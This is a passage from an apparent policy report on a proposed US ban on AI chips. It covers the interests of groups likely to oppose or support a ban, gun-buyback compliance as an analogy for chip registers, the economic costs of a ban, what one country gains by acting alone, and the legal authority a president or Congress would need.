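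OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would pay those higher prices. Infobae reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. Only part of this spending concerns chips, and the companies don't all want the same thing. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists export controls and the GAIN AI Act among Anthropic's lobbying subjects a year earlier, while AMD was lobbying on the Chip Security Act. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* reports that eight of the largest technology companies together spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from building it.

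The industry also has a serious argument against a ban. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that chip makers need revenue from a market larger than the United States alone to pay for their next generation of products. The paper is about export controls, but its reasoning applies more strongly to a ban that closed the home market. Huawei, meanwhile, would keep its customers and continue improving. Supporters of a ban can answer that they want chip development to slow down, but that answer is much weaker if development slows only in America.

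### Investors and election money

Investors and executives put larger sums into the 2026 elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

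Two rival groups of political committees focused on AI. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman help fund, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter regulation and says it spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were running in safe seats.

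The spending had mixed results. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. After that race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency committees together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

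The industry could stop a ban, however, with the support of just 41 senators or the president. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a vote, and a federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. Public First might not support a ban either, because NDTV Profit describes both groups as promoters of AI.

### Other owners, host states and the armed forces

Universities would object mainly to a cluster cap. Princeton has bought 300 H100s, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600. Both numbers are far above MIRI's proposed cap of 16. University researchers would worry about delays, inspections and limits on what they could study. Unlike Nvidia's lobbyists, they could testify to Congress as independent experts.

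Hospitals mostly need to run finished models, such as those that read scans, and could keep doing so under a sales ban until their equipment wore out. A rule that moved their chips to an outside facility would raise questions about patient records. Hospitals would probably seek an exemption instead of campaigning against the whole law, because few legislators would want to be seen refusing them.

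The armed forces would probably also resist a ban. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence officials could argue that rivals would not give up military AI, and could do so in classified briefings, where critics cannot respond. If Congress exempted the armed forces completely, some of the country's large clusters could escape civilian inspection.

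Game players and hobbyists would have little reason to care unless the law covered consumer graphics cards. If it did, millions of people would have a personal stake in it. One earlier case suggests they might bypass controls built into their cards. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that limited cryptocurrency mining, and by May 2022 developers of mining software had removed the limit completely.

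States and towns that host data centres have money at stake. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation counts $40 billion of past and planned investment in the state's data centres through 2030, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In Clarksville, Arkansas, the city council authorised up to $50 billion in bonds to equip one data centre before residents forced a referendum. Host states could join lawsuits against a federal ban or refuse to let their police help enforce it. A few have already passed laws protecting a "right to compute".

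### Who would support restrictions

Many critics of the AI industry have narrower aims than the backers of the Sanders and Casar bill. The Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, but its interest in AI is copyright. The members of Congress who are toughest on Nvidia mostly want to keep chips away from China, and the GAIN AI Act would have left more chips for American buyers. Many of these members would presumably oppose a domestic ban.

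Local voters look like the strongest potential supporters of a ban. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states approved nearly every proposed restriction on data centres. The count given earlier, 33 passed out of about 45, was incomplete. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* takes it from the website Data Centers on the Ballot. Early the next morning, that site also showed six more restrictions on course to pass, five with no results and one defeated.

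National Law Review later counted 41 measures, and voters favoured new limits on data centres in 40 of them. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives the tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, for the year up to 13 November. Of those 47 results, 46 limited data centres. The two counts are consistent if voters decided the other six measures on different dates. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Fox 2 Detroit, 2026) reports a consultancy's count of 44 restrictions approved in November. The consultancy may have included votes that others left out, such as the recall of local officials, which WVXU includes among Ohio's measures.

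The one exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where about three-quarters of voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before large industrial projects. In The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026), a councilman said the proposal could have led the developer to remove its data centre from the town's boundaries, which would have deprived the town of the tax revenue.

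Most of these campaigns began with residents. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than elected officials first proposed more than half the measures, and traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that opposed pollution from an xAI site. In Ohio, people told WVXU they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, heavy water use and secretive deals.

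A company could meet most of those objections and keep all its chips if it paid for its own power plant, built farther from homes and published its plans. The measures also allow a great deal of computing, since many apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, enough to power about 18,000 H100s. A cluster of that size is more than 1,100 times MIRI's cap and could reach MIRI's prohibition threshold in about 16 hours.

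A local limit also doesn't stop anyone from buying chips and installing them elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have so far delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Some people who voted for these measures surely also fear advanced AI, but the measures weren't about that. Advocates would be wrong to count all of these voters as supporters of a chip ban, although the campaigns show that residents can beat a much richer opponent.

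### Would individual owners obey?

The closest evidence on surrender and registration by individuals comes from guns, which are also durable, valuable and easy to keep at home.

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and pump-action shotguns, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996. The government imposed a temporary tax and paid owners a little over A$300 million for their guns. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, and paid owners about NZ$120 million. New York and Connecticut passed gun laws in 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Both states let existing owners keep weapons that the laws classed as assault weapons if they registered them.

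| Scheme | Official count | Estimated number of guns covered | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97: surrender for payment | About 640,000 | Nobody knew | Unknown |
| New Zealand, 2019: surrender for payment | About 61,000 | 56,000 to 173,000 | 35% to nearly all |
| Connecticut, 2013: registration | About 50,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | 13% to 50% |
| New York, 2013–14: registration | 44,485 | Up to 1 million | 4% or more |

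Official counts of the guns handed in are fairly reliable, but compliance rates are uncertain because governments had mostly never recorded who owned these guns. Before 1996, New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania did not register ordinary rifles and shotguns. Researchers estimate that the Australian buyback removed about a fifth of all the country's guns, but that isn't a compliance rate, since most guns remained legal. Owners handed in 80% of the banned guns if Australians had 800,000 of them, but only 40% if they had 1.6 million.

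New Zealand's range comes from estimates that the consultancy KPMG prepared for the police. The scheme was an almost complete success if the lower figure is right, but owners kept nearly two-thirds of the guns if the higher one is. The Connecticut range comes from a Hartford Courant report that owners had left at least 50,000 weapons, and perhaps 350,000, unregistered. The high American figures came from the gun industry, which opposed the laws and had a reason to show that they were failing. New York's count became public only in 2015, after a lawsuit.

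Owners could also comply with the American laws without registering their guns. They could sell a rifle in another state, or alter it so that it no longer counted as an assault weapon, since the laws defined assault weapons partly by features such as a pistol grip. Registration figures therefore understate compliance. A chip register would likewise show fewer chips than the authorities expected if owners sold chips abroad or split a cluster into lawful parts, even if no owner had broken the law.

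### Why compliance differed

Despite these uncertainties, the two buybacks probably achieved higher compliance than the two registers, even though owners in New York and Connecticut could keep their guns. Those owners got nothing for registering, and many feared that a later government would use the list to confiscate their weapons. Australians and New Zealanders had to give up their guns but received money for them. New Zealand paid up to 95% of a gun's list price, depending on its condition.

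Ownership records from before a ban also help compliance, because an owner the government already knows about has little to gain by staying silent. New Zealand already required individual permits for about 15,000 military-style weapons, so the police knew whom to contact about those. They had no such list for most of the other guns they had banned.

All four laws followed a massacre, so public shock alone cannot explain the difference. Political agreement may explain more. New Zealand's parliament passed its ban by 119 votes to one, and Australia's conservative prime minister led the campaign for his country's ban. In New York, several county sheriffs said they would not enforce the law, which gave owners reason to think they could ignore it safely. Connecticut made possession of an unregistered assault weapon a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, but this did not solve the problem,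 because heavy penalties do little to deter owners who expect never to be caught.

Four cases are not enough to separate the effect of payment from that of political agreement, since the countries that paid also had more agreement. Still, a government that wanted small owners to give up their chips would be unwise to offer no payment and rely on the penalty to make them register.

### How chips differ from guns

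Many American gun owners see their guns as part of their identity and as protection against the government, and they have a constitutional claim to keep them. Few people feel that way about a server, and a laboratory or start-up might willingly trade its chips for cheap computing time in a monitored facility. A hidden H100 also becomes less useful every year as newer chips surpass it, whereas a rifle hidden for 30 years still works. However, a ban could raise the H100's price by making newer chips scarce.

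The amounts of money are much larger, however, than the average of less than A$500 that Australia paid for each gun. The laboratory with 24 H100s would care a great deal about compensation, because the chips would cost roughly $750,000 at the price given earlier. A dishonest owner would also have more to gain from hiding or selling the chips.

The most important difference is that a few large companies own most AI chips, and they cannot easily hide them. Their accounts list the equipment, outside auditors check the accounts, and hundreds of employees know where the chips are. An executive who concealed a data centre would risk prison for little personal benefit. These companies would resist through lobbying, lawsuits and requests for exemptions, and most would probably obey once they had lost. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases suggest that not every company would, but both involve smaller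 firms and complicated chains of resale.

If large companies complied, the national compliance rate would be high even if small owners ignored the law. If organisations with auditors held 95% of America's 14 million H100-equivalents and reported all of them, while other owners reported half of theirs, the register would contain 97.5% of the total. If the other owners reported only at the lowest rate estimated for Connecticut, the register would still contain almost 96%, but about 609,000 H100-equivalents would be missing, though most of these might be scattered and harmless.

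The few people who wanted to train an illegal model would have the strongest reason not to register their chips. Gun buybacks have the same weakness, because the owners most willing to hand in a gun are rarely the ones most likely to use it in a crime. A buyback can still prevent some deaths without reaching the likely offenders, but a single missed group could defeat a chip ban.

### How resistance changes with the measure

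The table summarises how the opposition would probably change as the law became stricter. It is a judgement from the interests and cases above.

| Measure | Strongest opponents | Who might accept it | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new sales | Chip makers, AI developers, investors | Owners of large existing clusters | High for known sellers |
| Licence and register | Privacy groups, hobbyists if the threshold is low | Large cloud companies | High for companies, uncertain for small owners |
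| Cluster cap | Universities, start-ups, small cloud companies | Game players and companies whose sites qualify as monitored | High for large sites, uncertain near the cap |
| Possession ban | Nearly every owner | People who never wanted the chips | Probably poor among small owners without payment |

A few rich companies would fight a sales ban hard, but the ban would require almost nothing from existing owners. Nvidia would have less reason to fight a register, because it could keep selling chips, and large cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records. But if owners had to register even a single chip, the register would have the same problem as New York's, with many small owners who see no benefit in coming forward.

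A cluster cap would not affect most individuals. Its opponents would be organisations that own between a few dozen and a few thousand chips. These organisations have less money than Nvidia but attract more public sympathy. The government could reduce their opposition by paying to move their equipment and letting them keep using it. Barnett similarly argues that people would accept restraint more easily if they could keep running existing AI models.

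A possession ban would unite groups that otherwise have little in common, because Amazon, a children's hospital and a teenager with a gaming computer would all have something to lose. The largest companies could present their own objections as a defence of hospitals and gamers. A possession ban would also depend most heavily on owners surrendering their chips voluntarily, and the results of the gun schemes are very uncertain.

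The government could make any later limit easier to enforce by keeping the number of small owners low. Barnett suggests restricting direct sales to small buyers now and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centres instead. This would avoid taking chips from people who had already paid for them. It would also strengthen the biggest cloud companies, and universities and start-ups would have to trust those companies with their research.

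## What would a ban cost, and what would it achieve if other countries did not join?

The cost of a chip ban depends mostly on whether existing chips may keep running. A halt on new sales would hurt chip makers and investors immediately but leave today's AI services running. A cap on cluster size would cost little by itself, but much more if combined with limits on training. Requiring owners to surrender all existing high-performance chips would end most domestic AI services and could cost taxpayers several hundred billion dollars. A country that acted alone would bear these losses and might delay AI development by only months.

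### Money already spent and money still to come

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $515 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of 2026. Their forecasts for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion, most of it for chips and data centres.

A ban that began in January 2027 could not recover that money, so the ban's cost includes any future value it destroys in what the money bought, but not the spending itself. Under a sales halt, a finished data centre would keep earning and might earn more as computing became scarce, while a half-built one with no chips on order would be worth little.

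Bank of America estimates that the biggest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If a ban stopped that spending, the companies would keep the cash but lose the profits they hoped to make with it. Some shareholders might be relieved. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, as investors worried about the rising cost of AI. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in that quarter.

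Nvidia has contracts to pay its suppliers $390 billion, including $203 billion in the financial year that ends in January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia would presumably still owe much of this if it lost its customers.

### What each design would cost

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion in revenue from data-centre products. American buyers acquired about 78% of the world's new AI computing capacity in the first half of the year. If they also accounted for 78% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, a halt on domestic sales would cost Nvidia about $84 billion in revenue a quarter. Nvidia keeps 56% of its revenue as profit, so its shareholders would lose roughly $190 billion in profit a year. The buyers would save the purchase price but lose any extra value they expected from the chips.

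Nvidia could avoid much of this loss by selling the same chips abroad. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that the company expects $130 billion of revenue next quarter, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China, so demand outside China is strong. Banning exports too would keep the chips from going overseas, but it would cost Nvidia nearly all its revenue.

A cluster cap costs much less because owners can keep their chips in monitored facilities. If 5% of an American stock of 14 million H100-equivalents had to move, and moving cost a tenth of the 2025 purchase price, relocation would cost about $2.2 billion. Inspectors would add a few hundred million dollars a year. Companies could also keep buying chips for monitored sites. The larger loss would come from MIRI's limits on training, because much of the industry's investment assumes that new models will keep getting better. Barnett notes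 that data-centre construction already depends on this assumption, which makes restraint more expensive the longer a government waits.

The cap stays cheap only if inspectors trust their monitoring equipment. Barnett warns that otherwise states might have to switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, which would end the income from running existing models.

Full surrender would have that effect from the start. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025. Most of those people would lose the service or depend on computers in other countries. The government might also have to buy the chips.

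### Effects on growth and share prices

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, by the first official estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4%. Imported equipment does not add to GDP, which counts only what a country produces at home. When an American company imports a $30,000 chip, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment and AI imports roughly cancelled out in the updated figures for the same quarter, which suggests that most of the growth did not come from AI.

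Estimates for other periods vary widely. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points, while economists at Goldman Sachs put it at zero after subtracting imports. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that AI investment added 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, 0.4 points is about $130 billion and 1.3 points is about $420 billion. Slok's figure is hard to reconcile with the trade data unless he left most imports out of the calculation.

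A sudden halt could reduce growth by more than these figures, which measure only how much *rising* investment added to it. That contribution would drop to zero if investment stopped rising and turn negative if investment fell. The four companies' planned spending in 2026 equals about 2.3% of American GDP, though some of it is abroad, so halving it in a year would subtract a little over one percentage point from growth, before allowing for lower imports.

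Other industries could use some of the workers and materials that now go into data centres. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in several regions can't find construction workers, construction of everything except data centres has fallen since early 2025, and computer prices, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. A ban would free builders and electricians to build houses, though not immediately.

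Falling share prices are probably the bigger short-term danger. S&P Global (2026) says that rising AI shares have increased household wealth and supported consumer spending. A common rule of thumb is that households cut their annual spending by two to four cents for each dollar of share value they lose. If a ban halved Nvidia's value of about $6 trillion, and Americans owned all the shares, they would spend $60 billion to $120 billion less each year. Other companies' shares would fall too. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla make up more than 35% of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, up from 12% ten years ago, according to UA.News' *IMF warns AI stock decline threatens financial stability*. Not all of that value depends on AI, since Apple mostly sells phones and Tesla mostly sells cars.

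A ban would also put lenders at risk. The International Monetary Fund found $650 billion of debt financing behind $1.4 trillion of future commitments, which Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* attributes to just 14 deals. Borrowers who had promised to pay for computing that nobody could legally supply might default. The IMF was worried about an ordinary market correction, so some of these losses may come even without a ban, but a government that announced a sudden halt would take the blame for all of them.

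### What it would cost to buy the chips

At MIRI's 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a million H100-equivalents cost about $31 billion. The United States had around 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, that number would have doubled by late September 2026.

Newer chips cost less for the same computing power. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, and it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last three months of that year. The two periods overlap by less than a month, and revenue was rising, but the figures suggest a price of around $20,000 per H100-equivalent.

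The age of existing chips lowers their value only modestly. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the average unit of capacity is about a year old. A company that wrote off its chips evenly over five years would therefore still value them at about 79% of what it paid, or $24,700 per H100-equivalent at MIRI's price.

Scarcity could push the price up, so the table's highest price is double MIRI's, in line with the top resale prices for smuggled chips in China. The small-cluster columns are based on 1% or 5% of the 14 million being in clusters too small to monitor on site.

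| Price per H100-equivalent | All 14 million | All 28 million | Small clusters (1%) | Small clusters (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $280 billion | $560 billion | $2.8 billion | $14 billion |
| $24,700 | $346 billion | $692 billion | $3.5 billion | $17 billion |
| $31,250 | $438 billion | $875 billion | $4.4 billion | $22 billion |
| $62,500 | $875 billion | $1.75 trillion | $8.8 billion | $44 billion |

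Buying everything at MIRI's price would cost about 6% of a year's federal spending for the smaller stock and 12% for the larger one. The government could afford that once, but it would be buying the equipment to stop people from using it. Buying only the small clusters would cost at most a twentieth as much, and the large ones could keep running under supervision. The government could pay the university laboratory $750,000 for all 24 of its H100s, or $250,000 for the eight above the cap.

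These sums cover only chips. Owners would also ask to be paid for buildings, power connections and lost business, though whether they are legally entitled to any payment is a separate question. A ban would make chips scarcer and raise their price, so Congress should value them as of a date before the ban was announced. Compensation would shift the loss from owners to taxpayers without reducing it. The government could reduce the loss by leasing the chips back for permitted uses, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with uranium.

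### Losses that money does not show

Some of the people who would lose most from a ban don't own AI companies or their shares.

| Use | Who would bear the loss | Would monitored facilities avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, climate and physics simulations | Universities, forecasters and the public | Mostly, with some delay |
| Reading scans and other existing medical tools | Hospitals and patients | Mostly, if patient data can leave the hospital |
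| Medical research that needs more powerful general AI | Future patients | No, if training limits apply |
| Film effects, design and games | Studios, architects and players | Mostly, and few players would exceed the cap |
| Chips owned by start-ups | Founders and their customers | Partly, because they could rent |

A sales halt would harm science gradually, as equipment failed and researchers could not replace it. Under a cluster cap, a weather service could keep its supercomputer but would need inspectors. Inspectors at the national laboratories that simulate nuclear weapons would need security clearances.

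Many useful scientific models need far less computing than a chatbot. AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein shapes earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. That is below MIRI's approval threshold, and under the assumptions behind the cap, 16 H100s could do the training in just over two days. Scher and colleagues also promise exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Their draft would therefore preserve a good deal of medical AI, but not discoveries that depend on a much more capable general system. Nobody can say how many such discoveries there would be.

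Graphics work would be the easiest use to protect, because a ban could exempt products used outside data centres. Those products brought in $8.2 billion, or 7%, of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, so the ban would still cover the products that brought in almost all the rest. The exemption would need to limit how many cards one owner could connect, or people would build clusters from exempt cards.

Small firms would do worst under a sales halt, since established companies would keep their chips and newcomers could not buy any. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies reached $47.5 billion in one quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, so many businesses evidently want computing from other sources. A rule that allowed chips only in monitored facilities would let small firms rent computing, but it would concentrate power in the licensed firms.

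### How much time would one country gain?

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that an American pause might buy "around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They based this on a comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. They thought an agreement between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

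Epoch AI similarly estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Both estimates compare released models, so they exclude any that companies in either country are keeping private. They also predate most of the past year's progress.

Six months is how long China would need to reach the level at which America stopped. The delay to superintelligence could be longer or shorter. Suppose America would have needed L years to build it, China is g years behind, and China advances at r times the American pace. Then:

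Delay = (L + g) / r − L

This purely illustrative example assumes that America would have built superintelligence in three years without a ban (L) and that China is half a year behind (g). If China matches the American pace (r = 1), the ban delays superintelligence by six months. At 80% of that pace the delay is about 16 months, and at half of it four years. If China goes 20% faster, it builds superintelligence about a month sooner than America would have.

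China could well slow down without American competition. It has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its developers learn from American models and published methods, which would stop improving. They would then have to lead, which is usually harder than following. On the other hand, the Chinese government might see a chance to take the lead and spend much more. The six-month figure is a reasonable central guess if other conditions stay the same, but a ban would change many of them.

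### Where firms, chips and researchers might go

AI companies could not move abroad as quickly as China's cryptocurrency miners did in 2021, because a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that can take years to arrange. But they could rent computing power abroad. About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 20 million. That is about twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Other customers already use those chips, though a displaced American developer might outbid them.

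If the United States halted domestic sales but allowed exports, Nvidia would have a strong incentive to sell abroad the chips that Americans could no longer buy. New data centres would then be built in countries where American inspectors had no authority. The Sanders and Casar bill includes export controls for this reason. Those controls would also turn a domestic measure into a foreign-policy dispute with the countries that wanted the chips.

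Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems. A few hundred of them could staff a serious laboratory, and Barnett worries that they might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. They would still need tens of billions of dollars. Congress could forbid American investors to provide the money, but it could not stop a wealthy foreign government from doing so.

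### Would a ban speed up foreign chipmaking?

Brookings argues that keeping American chips from China encourages China to build its own, because Huawei gains the customers that Nvidia loses. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment worldwide, which could help it sell AI chips to the same buyers. ITIF notes that TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019, and that after American restrictions Huawei moved production to mainland China and had a slightly better version by 2022.

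After the United States restricted AI chip exports, China created a fund of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) for its chip industry in 2024. But by ITIF's own figures, China had already created funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, years before the restrictions, which weakens the claim that export controls caused the spending. China already wanted its own chip industry, though the restrictions probably made the effort more urgent and gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

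A purely domestic ban would leave Nvidia with more chips to sell abroad. If Washington let China buy them, Huawei would face more competition, but Chinese developers would get far more computing power, which is the opposite of what supporters of a ban want. Huawei's incentive to expand would be strongest if Washington stopped the exports too. A government acting alone therefore has to choose between helping Chinese AI developers now and helping Chinese chip makers later.

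### What a country could gain by going first

Supporters of going first can point to CFCs. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, so it could ask other countries to accept limits it had already placed on its own companies. A country that halted its largest AI projects would similarly show that it took the danger seriously. It would also learn how to run a register and inspect data centres before a treaty required it to.

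Going first would also weaken the United States in negotiation, because once it has stopped, China can benefit without promising anything. An American president might get more by preparing the law, publishing it, and offering to bring it into force on the day China did the same. Barnett and his colleagues at MIRI favour something like this. They want governments to track chips and exchange information now, and they expect lasting restraint to require each side to verify what the other is doing.

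The other reply is that the United States can influence what other countries build. Because American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, Washington could slow nearly everyone by stopping those companies' sales. ITIF, which opposes broad controls on chips, thinks controls on chipmaking machinery work much better, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." That machinery depends on American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so Washington would need the Netherlands and Japan to help restrain countries that might include their own companies' customers.

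The power to cut off other countries' chip supply is temporary, since it shrinks as China learns to do without foreign suppliers, and it doesn't affect chips already abroad. Very few countries have this power. If Britain or France alone banned AI chips, the ban would hurt its own researchers and companies but barely affect developers elsewhere. The Netherlands and Taiwan own few AI chips, but they could affect supply worldwide if the Netherlands refused to sell chipmaking machines or Taiwan refused to make processors.

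### What a reader must believe

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Whether a ban is worth its costs also depends on how much of that risk it would remove.

If a ban lowered American growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for ten years, the economy would be 0.4% smaller in the first year than without the ban and about 4% smaller in the tenth. The lost output over the decade would add up to 22% of a year's GDP, or $7 trillion. At 1.3 points a year, the loss would be about $23 trillion. Both figures are probably too high for lost investment alone, since workers would find other jobs, but too low if advanced AI would have made the economy grow much faster.

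Extinction would destroy all future output. If GDP is $32 trillion and the discount rate is two percentage points above the growth rate, that output is worth $32 trillion / 0.02 = $1,600 trillion today. A ban that costs $7 trillion is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.44 percentage points. If the ban costs $23 trillion, the threshold rises to about 1.4 points.

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should find an effective worldwide ban well worth these costs, but at 0.1% even a perfect ban would not be worth them. The calculation leaves out the other 96% of humanity and everything people value besides output, and counting either would strengthen the case for a ban.

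It also leaves out lives that better AI might save. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If a ten-year ban delayed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die, or about 0.18% of the population. If AI could have prevented half of all American deaths, about 15 million more people would die, or more than 4%. To support a ban, a person who expects that much from AI would need to believe that the ban would remove a much larger risk.

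A ban by one country is harder to justify. With a 10% risk, a delay of a few months would have to remove between 4% and 14% of the danger to be worth ten years of costs. It could do so if safety researchers used the time well, but the country would more likely be relying on its example to lead to an agreement. If an agreement would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, acting first would have to raise the chance of one by roughly 6 to 18 percentage points to justify the same costs. If the country gave up after two years without a partner, it would lose between $0.4 trillion and $1.2 trillion in output, and an increase of one percentage point would be enough. A short halt with a clear end date is therefore much easier to defend than an indefinite one.

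All of this assumes that a superintelligence built in China would be no more dangerous than one built in the United States. If losing the lead to China raised the risk from 10% to 11%, a ban that failed to produce an agreement would make the United States less safe as well as poorer.

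## What legal powers would a ban need, and what could courts strike down?

In the United States, Congress could almost certainly ban AI chips, but a president probably could not do so alone. Existing laws would let a president block many imports and perhaps demand reports on large clusters, but none clearly lets a president order American companies to give up chips they already own. If Congress passed a ban, owners would be more likely to win compensation than to keep their chips.

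### What existing laws allow

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the BIS chip rules, covers goods that leave the country or change hands abroad, and technology shared with foreigners inside the United States. It therefore does not apply to ordinary domestic sales. WilmerHale's doubts about using the Act against foreign rental companies would apply even more strongly to a rule on domestic ownership.

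The Defense Production Act of 1950, which does apply at home, lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate scarce materials. One section forbids people to hoard materials the president has designated as scarce. But it covers only amounts beyond the reasonable needs of a business or household, and a cloud company whose chips are all in use could easily show that it needs them. The Act exists to make sure industry can supply the armed forces, so a court would probably be sceptical of a president who used it to shut an industry down.

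The Act is more useful for a register. In October 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to order the owners of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second to report their location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule, so no court decided whether the government could use the Act this way. A register of a few giant sites might well survive a legal challenge, but a register of everyone with more than 16 chips would be much harder to defend as a survey of the defence industry.

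The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has the broadest wording. A president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can regulate or prohibit the import, "holding" and "use" of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. But the university laboratory with 24 H100s owns them outright, and the danger from a model that an American company trains in Texas does not come from abroad.

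The U.S. Supreme Court set another limit on the Act in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs, which raised more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Six of the nine Justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They did not limit the power to prohibit imports, which is explicit in the Act. A president could therefore have a stronger legal basis under the Act for banning foreign chips than for imposing tariffs on them.

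Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 is another possible basis for an import ban. It lets the president "adjust" imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security, and Trump used it for the chip tariff of January 2026. Because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, blocking imports would come close to banning new sales until American factories could take over that work. An import ban would not affect the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents already in the country.

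### Why a president would probably need Congress

A president who tried to stretch one of these laws to impose a full ban would also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize the executive to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. A chip ban would be of similar importance, since the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres.

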